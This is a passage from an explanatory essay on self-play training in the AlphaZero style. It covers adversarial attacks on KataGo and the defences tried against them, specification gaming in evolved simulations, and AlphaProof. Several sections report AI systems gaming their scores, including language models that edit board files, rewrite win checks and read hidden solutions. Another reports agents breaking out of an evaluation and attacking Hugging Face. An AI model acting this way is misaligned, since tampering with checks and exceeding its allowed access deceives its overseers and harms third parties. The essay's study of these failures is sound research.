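The scale of the target may also matter. Pasqualini and colleagues divided the margin by 81, the number of points on the board. The gap between a half-point win and a half-point loss is then about 0.012, compared with 2 when the target is $z$. A network can therefore predict margins very accurately and still be wrong about who wins close games.

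This was a single run on a small board, and it used two different measures of success. The network trained on margins, but a new version had to win 55% of 400 games to replace the old one.

In other games, the margin has worked better. Carcassonne is a board game in which players lay tiles and collect points. *On the Evolution of the MCTS Upper Confidence Bounds for Trees* (2021) compared two tree searches that played it with 400 simulations per move. The search that used the score difference won 93 of 100 games against the one that used only wins, draws and losses. A margin can separate two moves even when the search is too short to tell which one wins. (The change may also have reduced exploration, since a 20-point lead outweighs the exploration bonus far more than a result of +1 does.)

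The result of a game can be the right definition of success and still be hard to learn from. *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (2018) reports that an agent trained on the video game's built-in score could ignore a chance to attack the enemy base and miss its best opportunity to win. But training on wins and losses alone also worked relatively poorly against a difficult opponent.

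Some Go programs value both winning and the margin. KataGo maximises mostly its chance of winning, plus a smaller term for the margin. SAI, which Pasqualini's group built from Leela Zero, estimates how its chance of winning would change with the *komi*, the bonus points that White receives for moving second. If a position would still be winning with five extra points for the opponent, the lead is comfortable. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) describes a setting that uses these estimates to seek larger wins while putting winning first. With such settings off, SAI behaved much like AlphaGo. In an even game reported in *SAI* (2019), it beat a strong Korean amateur by 2.5 points, although its own evaluations suggest that it was playing suboptimal moves from move 20 onwards.

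### A game that people would score the other way

An attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, is a harder case for the definition. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues used an AlphaZero-style loop to train an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary's search used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.

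Human amateurs can beat the adversary, but it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, a version about as strong as a top-100 European player. Training the adversary took about 20 GPU days, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo.

The adversary wins by getting KataGo to pass too early. It secures one corner and scatters stones elsewhere, inside areas that KataGo has surrounded. A human player would call these stones dead, because KataGo could capture them if the game went on. KataGo passes, apparently because it has already won. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game.

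The Tromp-Taylor rules, a computer scoring method that AlphaGo Zero also trained with, count an empty area for a player only if it touches none of the opponent's stones. The adversary wins because its scattered stones keep most of KataGo's territory from counting, while its own corner counts in full. Human players would normally agree on which stones were dead and remove them before counting, and KataGo would then win easily.

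Several Go players argued that the fault lies in the rules, in an online discussion of the attack, *Adversarial policies beat professional-level Go AIs*. They argued that KataGo played Go as people understand it, and that the adversary won on a technicality of computer scoring that no human opponent would accept. One commenter praised KataGo for doing what its users want instead of optimising for the computer's rules.

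The other reading is that KataGo played badly under rules it had trained on. Wang and colleagues had turned off its optional features for human-style play, and the network receives the current rules as an input. KataGo trained under many rule sets, and the version used in these matches was at least as common in training as any other. That version removes some dead stones automatically, but only inside territory whose borders the opponent could never capture. KataGo's borders in the published games weren't that secure, so it lost under its training rules too. One commenter who had blamed a mismatch in the rules checked this point and withdrew the objection.

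Search almost eliminates the mistake. The researchers' project page, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that the attack stops working once KataGo uses even a little tree search. The paper's results are slightly less absolute. At 8 visits per move, the adversary won 15% of games, or 88% if it simulated KataGo's entire search while planning. When the search considers both sides passing, the rules score the game as an exact loss.

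The recovery shows that the program has the right rules, but it doesn't show that the network had much chance to learn this consequence of them. Ordinary self-play opponents rarely fill the board with doomed stones and then pass. Defenders of KataGo also point out that its policy network is meant to suggest moves to a search, and that few people use it alone.

The second reading is the better account of KataGo's loss. The score was exact, KataGo had trained on it, and passing was a losing move. But the first reading is right that this score isn't quite the game people play. From the adversary's side, the match looks a lot like reward hacking. **Its win rate rose to 99.9% under rules that a computer applied perfectly, while its Go stayed worse than an amateur's.**

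A fix to the passing rule brought its own problem. Wang and colleagues prohibited KataGo from passing while it still had moves to make outside territory that was already secure. The adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games, and KataGo's ordinary strength barely changed. But Go has standoffs, called *seki*, in which whoever plays first loses stones and both players should leave the position alone. In one such position, the original KataGo passed and won by 8.5 points. The modified version had to play, and lost by 25.5. (A later attack, which captures a large ring of stones, doesn't depend on passing or on the choice of scoring rule.)

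### Worlds that compute the wrong result

A short program can work out who has won a game of chess or Go, and anyone can check it. A simulated physical world is much harder to get right, because the program has to approximate continuous motion and its author can't test every situation.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects 32 anecdotes, mostly about programs that repeatedly vary a population of designs and keep the ones that score best. The selection pressure is similar to that in expert iteration, though these programs use no tree search or distillation. In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures to swim. His simulator made small errors when a body part moved quickly, and some creatures evolved to twitch tiny parts of their bodies. The errors added up to free energy that drove them through the water at impossible speeds.

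In a later project, the simulator saved computation by taking longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells. Evolution produced creatures with only a few cells, whose feet sank into the ground between steps. The simulator pushed the feet back out, and the creatures moved across the floor by vibrating.

In another case, physicists wanted low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and evolution put every atom at the same point in space. The physicists corrected their model to prevent this. Evolution then found low-energy arrangements that broke a different physical law, and the physicists gave up on the collaboration.

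These failures differ from what happened when Sims first tried to evolve walking. He scored creatures on their average speed over ten seconds, and they grew tall and fell over. A better simulator wouldn't have helped, because the physics and the measured speed were already correct and the fault was in using speed to define walking.

The simulated hide-and-seek game in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) is harder to classify. Hiders score +1 when all of them are hidden and −1 when a seeker can see any of them, and seekers get the opposite score. Both sides learned by self-play, without search. The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, then the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in, and then the hiders learned to move the ramps far away and lock them in place.

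The researchers expected this to be the last stage. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers had learned to use a locked ramp to climb onto a box and "surf" it to the shelter. The simulator let players apply a force to themselves even when they weren't touching the ground, so a seeker who stood on a box and held on to it could make it move.

Someone who treats the simulator's code as the rules will call box surfing a clever legal move. Someone who has the playground game in mind will call it a cheat. Chess doesn't raise this question, because there is no real-world chess for the rules to copy badly. **A game's rules can settle what winning means only if people want nothing from the game beyond what the rules describe.**

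The hiders responded by locking every box before they built their shelter. An opponent that keeps learning can reduce the gain from an exploit, if the game gives it a way. Sims's swimmers had no opponent, so he had to correct the simulator himself. Even in hide-and-seek, the defence was incomplete, and the hiders' average score kept falling, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock all the boxes.

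Baker and colleagues kept the players in the arena by deducting 10 points from any player that went too far outside it. A penalty deters a player only while breaking the rule would gain it less than the penalty takes away, whereas AlphaZero can't choose an illegal move, however much the move would help it.

### When the player can reach the scoreboard

In 1997, an AI class at the University of Texas at Austin held a tournament of five-in-a-row on an infinite board. One student entered a neural network trained by evolution. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* recounts that the network won many games by placing a mark extremely far from all the others. The opposing programs expanded their stored copy of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, and so forfeited the game.

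On an infinite board, a distant square is as legal as a near one. The tournament also recorded the results correctly, since a program that crashes forfeits. But the move won by crashing the opponents' programs, an effect that the rules of five-in-a-row don't mention. Confinement therefore requires both that players make only legal moves and that those moves affect the result only in the ways the rules specify.

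A program can also interfere with the scoring directly. One evolutionary system for repairing faulty software scored each candidate by comparing its output with correct answers stored in files. When a candidate deleted those files, the scoring program had nothing left to compare and gave full marks to that candidate and all the others.

AlphaZero has no move that edits the game's record, but if it did, its search would find that move quickly. Suppose a position has 30 ordinary moves, all with an average value of 0, and a 31st that edits the record to show a win. The policy network gives the edit a prior of 1% and divides the rest equally among the other moves. With the PUCT rule and $c_{\text{puct}} = 1$, the search gives each ordinary move three visits before it tries the edit, which takes 90 of its 800 simulations. The edit then returns an exact result of +1, so it gets the remaining 710.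 The network learns to match the edit's 89% share of the visits. One round of the loop would be enough to turn a Go player into a program that edits records.

Language models that play games through a computer often have a way to tamper with the game. *Winning at All Cost* (2025) gave models a game of tic-tac-toe stored in ordinary files, against a program that played perfectly, so honest play could achieve a draw at best. The most common way of cheating was to edit the file that recorded the board, for example by removing the opponent's pieces or taking an extra turn. Some models tried to rewrite the test for a win or replace the opponent with a weaker one. Others, when told not to lose, quit the game. Language models have sometimes tampered with computer chess games too.

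Measuring how often this happens is difficult if someone has to read every transcript and decide what counts as cheating. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, avoided this problem by planting the loopholes themselves. They wrapped 21 text games in a simulated file system, where a model could list, read and write files as well as play. Because every action went through the wrapper, a program could detect when a model used a planted loophole. They tested twelve models, which played each game in five runs of three games. The table shows how many runs had a model use the loophole at least once.

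| Planted loophole | What counts as using it | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden solution | Reading a file that contains the answer | 12.7% |
| Bug in the game's code | Exploiting it, such as by putting a large disk on a smaller one in Tower of Hanoi | 34.8% |
| Exposed instructions | Reading the opponent's private instructions | 17.5% |
| Editable instructions | Adding text to what the opponent sees each turn | 3.8% |

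The average rate across the four types of loophole was 17.2%. Model averages ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast, but a model's rate on one loophole poorly predicted its rate on another. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the planted bugs in 8% of runs, less than any other model, but edited the opponent's instructions in 31%. Seven of the twelve models never edited them.

In smaller experiments, Roth and colleagues found that most models cheated more when the puzzles were harder. Explicitly forbidding cheating reduced it but did not eliminate it. Telling models that their existence depended on winning made little difference, and two of the five models tested cheated less under this pressure. When a model could remember its previous games of Wordle, a word-guessing puzzle, and had used the hidden solution once, it almost always did so again.

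Some of these cases may be innocent. The main test's instructions didn't say whether models could look through the files, so a model might have opened one without intending to cheat, and a weak player can trigger a bug by accident. The repeated use in Wordle is harder to explain this way, and some models acknowledged the rules in their written reasoning before breaking them.

The experiment didn't train the models on these games, so the rates are only a starting point for such training. If a loophole helps a model win, and each round of training adds one unit to the log-odds of using it, as in the earlier example with the Gumbel target, a model that uses the loophole in 17% of games would use it in about 60% after two rounds.

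Models can also look for the scoring system when they haven't been given access to it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) reports that OpenAI agents that broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

### Consequences that stay on the board

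Closed rules help AlphaZero succeed in two ways. They protect the score, because a player can change it only by playing. They also limit the damage a bad player can do. In the earlier trap example, training made the player with the frozen value network worse, but the only consequence was that it lost at a board game.

This second kind of protection doesn't depend on the score being right. If a program that trades shares is scored on profit, its score can have all three of the properties that make a game result exact: the owner wants profit, the accounts are correct to the penny, and the exchange rejects every order that breaks its rules. But the program's orders also move prices for everyone else, and if the most profitable strategy sets off a crash, training will strengthen that strategy as readily as any other.

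Limiting what a program can affect is therefore a separate source of safety from scoring it accurately. Chess provides both, because the same short list of rules determines who wins and what a move can do. Outside games, making the score more accurate doesn't limit what the program can affect. The trading program's accounts were already perfect, but that didn't protect the people on the other side of its trades.

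## What does playing against itself add, and what does it miss?

A game comes with closed rules and exact results, but the training's designer chooses the opponent. AlphaZero plays against a copy of itself, so the two sides are about equally strong at every stage.

A network would learn much less from a fixed opponent. If an untrained network plays every game of Go against a perfect player, it loses them all, so the value loss is smallest when it predicts $v = -1$ for every position. The search then finds the same value after every move, so its visits follow the priors, and training on those visits leaves the policy unchanged. A strong network that wins every game against a random opponent stops improving in the same way, with $v = +1$ everywhere.

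Results tell us the most when either side could win. Suppose a change to the player adds 20 Elo points. If the player wins a fraction $p$ of its games, the change raises $p$ by about $0.115\,p(1-p)$, and the standard error over $n$ games is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For the gain to be twice the standard error, we need

$$n \approx \frac{300}{p(1-p)}.$$

| Opponent is weaker by | Chance of winning | Games needed to detect the gain |
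|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | 1,200 |
| 200 points | 76% | 1,700 |
| 400 points | 91% | 3,700 |
| 800 points | 99% | 31,000 |

The number of games is the same if the opponent is stronger by that amount. AlphaGo Lee would have been far too strong for AlphaGo Zero at the start of training and easy to beat at the end.

Wang and colleagues faced this problem when they trained adversaries against KataGo, because a random network almost always loses to a strong one. They built a ladder of opponents, which self-play provides automatically. The ladder for their second adversary had 28 steps, from an early, weak version of KataGo to a late one that searched 131,072 positions per move. The adversary moved up when it won more than half its games, or three quarters on the later steps.

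A self-play opponent also learns to punish mistakes. Suppose a move loses if the opponent finds the one correct reply out of 20, and wins otherwise. Against a random opponent, the move averages $0.95 - 0.05 = +0.9$, so training reinforces it. Against an opponent that knows the reply, it averages −1. In self-play, a network that learns to play this move also has to respond to it as the opponent.

### Learning without an opponent

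The loop doesn't strictly need an opponent, as MuZero's training on Atari games shows.

Laterre, Fu and colleagues (2018), in *Ranked Reward*, replaced the self-play opponent with the program's own recent results. They applied this to bin packing, where the aim is to fit a set of boxes into the smallest possible container. If the threshold is the 75th percentile, a new packing counts as a win when it beats three quarters of the program's recent packings and as a loss otherwise. The threshold rises as the program improves, so wins never become automatic. On the problems they tested, the program beat plain MCTS, standard heuristics and integer-programming solvers.

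*Discovering Faster Matrix Multiplication Algorithms with Reinforcement Learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) describes AlphaTensor, a DeepMind system based on AlphaZero that searches for ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications. AlphaTensor plays a single-player game in which each move adds one multiplication to the method and subtracts one point from the score. For 4 × 4 matrices in arithmetic modulo 2, it found a method with 47 multiplications, when the best known method had 49. The network also trained on random problems with known solutions, which gave it examples of success that didn't depend on its own skill.

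These systems show that a rising threshold or solved examples can keep the difficulty at a useful level. But packing boxes involves no opponent. A Go player has to handle whatever position its opponent steers it into, so it needs to practice against one that looks for its weaknesses.

### Going in circles

Beating its previous version doesn't always make a program stronger, because wins can be *non-transitive*. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, paper beats rock and scissors beats paper, but rock beats scissors.

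The table shows self-play on this game with the Gumbel target from earlier, $\pi'(a) \propto \pi(a)\exp(5q(a))$. Here $q(a)$ is the exact average result of throw $a$ against the current policy.

| Round | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Average result against the previous round | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% | – | 0.30 |
| 1 | 18% | 78% | 4% | +0.21 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0% | 63% | 37% | +0.30 | 0.63 |
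| 3 | 0% | 1% | 99% | +0.62 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 1% | 0% | 99% | +0.02 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 51% | 0% | 49% | +0.50 | 0.49 |
| 6 | 99% | 0% | 1% | +0.49 | 0.99 |

Every new policy beats the one before it, consistent with the policy-improvement guarantee. But after six rounds the player is back to throwing rock, and it's much easier to exploit than at the start. A player that chose each throw a third of the time would have an exploitability of 0.

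*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) separates games into transitive and cyclic components. In a purely transitive game, each player has a single strength, and the difference between two strengths determines the result, as Elo ratings assume, so a player that beats the latest version is stronger. In a purely cyclic game, every player's wins and losses cancel out over the whole field, so no player is stronger overall and self-play can cycle through the same strategies forever.

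Chess and Go leave less room for cycles than rock-paper-scissors, because both players see the whole position. A perfect player exists in principle, and nobody can beat it on average over both colours. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that games like Go become more transitive as skill increases. Players of middling strength can beat each other in many different ways, which is why the spinning top is wide in the middle, but there are fewer ways to play very well. On this view, cycles might slow self-play early on but shouldn't matter much among very strong players.

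One remedy for cycles is to train against earlier versions as well as the latest one. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, did this with a league of opponents. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) described it in *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. The main agents played against themselves and past members of the league, with more games against the members that tended to beat them. Other agents, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in the main agents and didn't have to play well against anyone else. The main agents then had to learn to beat the exploiters too.

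AlphaZero had no league. AlphaGo Zero's rating had risen smoothly without one, which seemed to support the idea that cycles don't matter much in Go.

### The ring attack on KataGo

Wang and colleagues first beat KataGo by getting it to pass too early. They then prohibited those passes and trained a second adversary, which exploited a much more serious weakness.

The adversary's network started with random weights and needed about a fiftieth as much computation per position as KataGo's. Like the first adversary, it trained against a frozen copy of KataGo, a method called *victim-play*. It learned only from its own turns, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. Its search could query KataGo's network about any position but had no access to the weights, and in the game itself the adversary could only place stones or pass.

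| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

KataGo had the passing fix in the first two rows only. Without the fix, the adversary won 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits. KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits, and at ten million visits it takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The last row covers only 50 games, so the true rate could be from about 58% to 84%.

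Training the adversary took 14.0% of the compute used to train KataGo and less than 2% as many games. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's compute, already won 94% of games at 4,096 visits.

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary places a small group, which KataGo surrounds with a ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and its estimate often reflects the danger only one move before it loses the ring.

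The adversary's 95.7% win rate puts KataGo's exploitability at 0.91 or higher, out of a maximum of 1, if each side plays Black and White equally often. Yet the adversary is bad at Go. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and the KGS Go server ranked it at about 17 kyu, a novice level, over more than 2,300 games. The comparison with humans is slightly unfair to the adversary, since its search modelled their replies as KataGo's. Still, the results form a cycle in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and ordinary amateurs beat the adversary.

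People can use the attack too. A Go expert on the team learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on KGS, without help from a computer. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, though a human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Other players have used the attack against several other strong Go programs.

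More search corrects some of KataGo's mistakes against the adversary, but not all of them. Wang and colleagues took ten positions where KataGo had made its losing mistake against an earlier version of the adversary. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight. The final adversary had trained against stronger searches and set up its traps more moves in advance. Given a billion visits in five positions from games it had lost with a million, KataGo chose a losing move in all five.

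### Why self-play didn't find it

Defeats train the value network to lower a rating that is too high, but only if the opponent can exploit the mistake. In self-play, the opponent uses the same network, which also rates the ring as safe, so the opponent has no reason to attack it.

Suppose capturing a ring takes five preparatory moves, and the network would play each one 5% of the time when it came up in the sequence. The full sequence would then occur about once in 3.2 million opportunities. KataGo trained on 56.6 million games, so even if every game offered an opportunity, its training games would include only about 18 examples. Victim-play avoids this problem by training a separate adversary network, which can learn to attack rings because doing so wins games.

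In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's developer, David Wu, explains why the network may misjudge groups of stones that loop back on themselves. A group in Go can survive if it has two secure empty spaces, called *eyes*. Players commonly judge whether an eye is secure by counting how many of its four diagonal neighbours the opponent holds. This rule of thumb usually works, but it fails for looped groups. Such groups are rare in training, so Wu thinks the network wrongly applies patterns from ordinary groups to them. Humans can make the same mistake at first, but they usually understand the exception once someone explains it.

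KataGo didn't become steadily harder to exploit as training raised its average strength, either. Wang and colleagues found that an attack developed against the latest network also worked well against one from about a quarter of the way through training, but not against a much earlier, far weaker one.

The weakness isn't unique to KataGo. Wang and colleagues report that Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022) independently trained an adversary against a replica of AlphaZero in Go. The adversary won 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when the replica used 800 visits.

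### Three attempts to defend against it

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions with rings. By May 2023, the original adversary couldn't win any of 50 games against the newest network, even when that network used only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, about half its original training. It won 47% of games against the network at 4,096 visits per move, using a slightly different ring.

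In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether stronger defences would do better. The first defence was training on ring positions for more than twice as long, which they tested by attacking KataGo networks from December 2023 and May 2024. A new ring attack beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games, even at 65,536 visits.

Another adversary found an unrelated weakness in the December 2023 network. It got KataGo to give away two stones for nothing, then relied on a rule against repeating an earlier board position to stop KataGo from recapturing. Training this adversary took 6% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, a setting at which KataGo is well above superhuman strength, but did much worse when KataGo searched more deeply.

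For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then the adversary against the improved KataGo. Games against the adversary made up 18% of KataGo's training in each round, and the rest was self-play, so that KataGo would still play ordinary Go well.

KataGo learned to usually beat the latest adversary and all the earlier ones when it had at least 16 visits. But new adversaries kept finding variations on the ring that it couldn't handle, even though to a human the differences were subtle and made the attack no harder to stop.

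The most worrying result came from a new adversary that hadn't taken part in the nine-round arms race. It took less than 5% of the defender's compute to train, but it beat the final KataGo in 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits per move. At 4,096 visits, its win rate fell to 4%. The nine rounds therefore protected KataGo against an attack that took little compute to train, provided that KataGo used more visits per move.

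They gave less protection against an adversary that used more compute. The arms race's final adversary, which used 26% of the defender's compute, won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. A perfect player would win at least half, so this result doesn't put a lower limit on exploitability. The score is still remarkable, because the adversary otherwise plays weakly and the defender is far stronger than any human.

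The third defence was to replace the network. KataGo used a *convolutional* network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, so it might have had trouble recognising a large ring. Tseng and colleagues instead trained a Go program with a *vision transformer*, which can connect distant parts of the board directly. They estimated that the program reached the level of top human players with 32,768 visits. After further training against it, the ring adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

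Convolution therefore can't be the whole explanation, though a larger transformer might do better. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, because a program that only plays opponents like itself is unlikely to explore strange positions. Their experiments don't establish this, since all the programs they tested learned through self-play. The weakness could also come from how neural networks generalise. The arms race supports this second explanation, because KataGo encountered thousands of rings during it and still didn't learn a general rule for judging them.

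A league like AlphaStar's might help by supplying a wider range of opponents. Both research groups suggest this, but neither tested a full league in Go. Finding attacks would also have to take less compute, since training the adversaries in the nine-round arms race took 18 times as much as training the defenders. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a possible shortcut called MADRID, which searches for situations a player handles badly and doesn't require training an adversary.

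### The defences in 2026

In the Go Magic interview, which appeared in March 2026, Wu says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of ring positions that it used to get wrong. Most of the improvement comes from adding examples by hand. Wu nonetheless considers the underlying problem unsolved, because rings can vary in size, in how many eyes they have, and in how they interact with other groups. There are too many combinations to cover with examples. (The recording may be older than the article, since the interviewer places the original attack only a year or two in the past.)

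KataGo has also released transformer networks. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, says in its announcement *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that these networks make fewer mistakes in complicated fights. That may help in ordinary play, but the earlier transformer's losses are a reason to test the new networks against freshly trained adversaries before assuming the ring problem is fixed.

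KataGo can also lose without falling for a strange attack. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1 with a head start of two stones, as 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports. In the deciding game, Shin had five hours and KataGo had 20 seconds per move. Shin won by avoiding fights and protecting territory. The best human player still needed a head start in ordinary Go, whereas the expert on Wang's team had given an earlier KataGo a nine-stone head start and won with the ring attack.

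### Was the score at fault?

The ring attack works because KataGo plays badly when a ring appears on the board, not because KataGo hacked its reward. Its training counted a lost game as a loss, and the attack works under any normal way of scoring Go.

Defenders of self-play can also argue that the test is unfair. No practical Go program plays perfectly, so each has some weakness, and an attacker who can play a million practice games against a frozen copy is likely to find it. No human professional has ever faced an opponent like that. KataGo also remains superhuman against people who don't use the attack, which is what most of its users care about.

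These points explain why a weakness exists, but not why the weakness is so basic. Tseng and colleagues wanted KataGo to avoid mistakes that a human could easily correct, which is a much lower standard than perfect play. Novices can learn to defend against the ring, but KataGo kept losing to new versions of it after years of extra training.

KataGo trained to win against copies of itself, but its users want it to win against anyone. These goals coincide at perfect play, because perfect play doesn't depend on the opponent. Before that point, winning against itself is a proxy for winning against everyone, even when the rules score every game correctly. More rounds of self-play improve the proxy, but they can leave a weakness in place if neither side can exploit it.

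## Does the method carry over to mathematics, code and language models?

KataGo's blind spot survived because its training opponents shared it. A mathematical proof doesn't depend on an opponent in this way, since the theorem holds if every step is valid. But mathematics doesn't automatically supply new practice problems, as a game does when better play leads to new positions.

| | Games | Formal proofs | Software tests | Open-ended tasks |
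|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what decides success? | The rules | A proof checker | Tests that someone wrote | People, or a model trained on their judgements |
| Can that be cheated? | Not by legal moves on the board | Only through a fault in the checking software or a wrongly stated theorem | Yes, by code that fails where nobody tested, or that tampers with the tests | Yes, by answers that look better than they are |
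| Is there an opponent? | Yes, usually a copy of the player | No | No | Not usually |
| What supplies new problems? | Self-play | Translated problems and variants of them | Existing software and its known bugs | Users' requests |

### AlphaProof

DeepMind's AlphaProof, described in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), is the closest counterpart to AlphaZero in mathematics. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean user builds a proof with *tactics*, commands that transform whatever remains to be proved. Tactics can be complicated, but together they have to produce a complete argument in Lean's basic logic, which a small program called the *kernel* checks.

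AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters. It reads the current state of a proof, suggests tactics (its policy) and estimates how many more the proof needs (its value). Unlike AlphaZero, it learned from human work first. DeepMind trained it on about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of code and mathematical text, then on 300,000 examples of tactics from proofs that people had written. The main loop has five steps:

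1. *Translate.* A version of Google's Gemini language model turns about a million problems in ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. Many are different translations of the same problem.
2. *Assign.* A program picks a statement and asks AlphaProof, at random, either to prove it or to disprove it.
3. *Search.* A tree search tries tactics, and Lean works out what each one leaves to be proved.
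4. *Check.* Lean accepts or rejects the finished proof or disproof. A separate final check allows only Lean's three standard axioms.
5. *Learn.* The network trains on the tactics in successful proofs and disproofs. The program discards failed attempts.

The second step partly fills the role of a self-play opponent. As in games, the most informative problems are those whose outcome is uncertain, so the step favours statements that are new or that AlphaProof solves only some of the time. It also allows more search for statements that AlphaProof has recently failed to solve.

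Each tactic costs one point, so the value of a position is minus the number of tactics still needed. When a tactic splits the goal into parts that all need proofs, only the longest part counts. Parts that need 3 and 10 tactics score −10, while parts that need 6 and 7 score −7, although both add up to 13. AlphaProof therefore learns to split problems evenly. If $T$ is the estimated number of tactics left after a move, the search gives that move the score

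$$Q = \gamma^{T-1},$$

where $\gamma$ is a constant below 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a move that leaves 3 tactics scores 0.81 and one that leaves 10 scores 0.39. The search then uses a version of AlphaZero's PUCT rule. At a split it reverses the preference and works on the hardest part first, since the easy parts are worthless if the hard one fails.

AlphaZero's policy copies the result of every search, including searches that a wrong value estimate misled. AlphaProof's policy copies only tactics that led to an accepted proof or disproof. If the value network overrates a dead end, the search wastes time there, but the dead end never becomes a training example. **The price is that any fault in the checker goes straight into the policy.**

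### Why a wrong translation can still teach

Shortly before the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the translator correctly translated 60% of 50 olympiad test problems on its first attempt, but only a third of the combinatorics problems.

If the translator drops the condition from "every prime greater than 2 is odd", the Lean statement becomes "every prime is odd", which is false. AlphaProof can disprove it because 2 is an even prime, and the network learns something about finding counterexamples. If the translator writes "greater than 20" instead, the statement is true but weaker, and its proof is still valid. In both cases the checker's result is correct for the statement it was given, so a mistranslation changes the problem without making the result wrong.

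Some of these exercises are nearly useless because their assumptions contradict each other, and anything follows from a contradiction. A translation might assume, for example, that a number is both less than 3 and greater than 5. AlphaProof will prove such a statement quickly, and the assigning program then gives it low priority. The same mistake is more serious in a test, because the proof counts as a solution even though it doesn't solve the original problem. Lean users found that DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a theorem-proving model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had apparently proved one mistranslated benchmark problem this way.

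Translation also took a lot of compute, about 100,000 TPU-days compared with about 80,000 for the main training loop. In Go, producing new problems takes no compute beyond playing the games.

### Practising on variants of one problem

When ordinary search fails on a hard problem, AlphaProof can train on that problem specifically. Gemini writes simpler versions, generalisations, possible intermediate results and analogous problems, then writes variants of the promising ones for up to 15 rounds. This produces hundreds of thousands of statements for each target problem. AlphaProof runs its usual training loop on these statements and the target together.

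| Computing per problem | Past olympiad problems solved (no geometry) | Putnam (university competition) problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes of search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours of search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days of training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days of training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The search in the last row used 1,000 times as much compute as the 12-hour search and solved about 15 percentage points more of each set. Even with the most compute, the system solved only 20.3% of the combinatorics problems.

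At the 2024 olympiad, experts translated the problems into Lean by hand. Several problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini proposed hundreds of candidate answers and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. AlphaProof then proved three of the five non-geometry problems, including one that only five human contestants had solved. Another DeepMind system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together the two systems scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof took up to three days on some problems, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024).

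AI has since gone further. In July 2026, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced that their AI systems had earned perfect scores on that year's olympiad, as AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found it with Claude, the company's AI model, as Understanding AI describes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The day after its release, following several independent checks, the Lean community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

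Hubert and colleagues had described research mathematics as a considerable next step because it involves building new theory as well as solving problems with known concepts. The Riemann proof shows that AI can now help settle a major research problem, with a proof checker to confirm the result. It is weaker evidence for AlphaProof's training loop, because Claude is a general-purpose language model and Alpöge guided its approach.

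### Faults in the checking software

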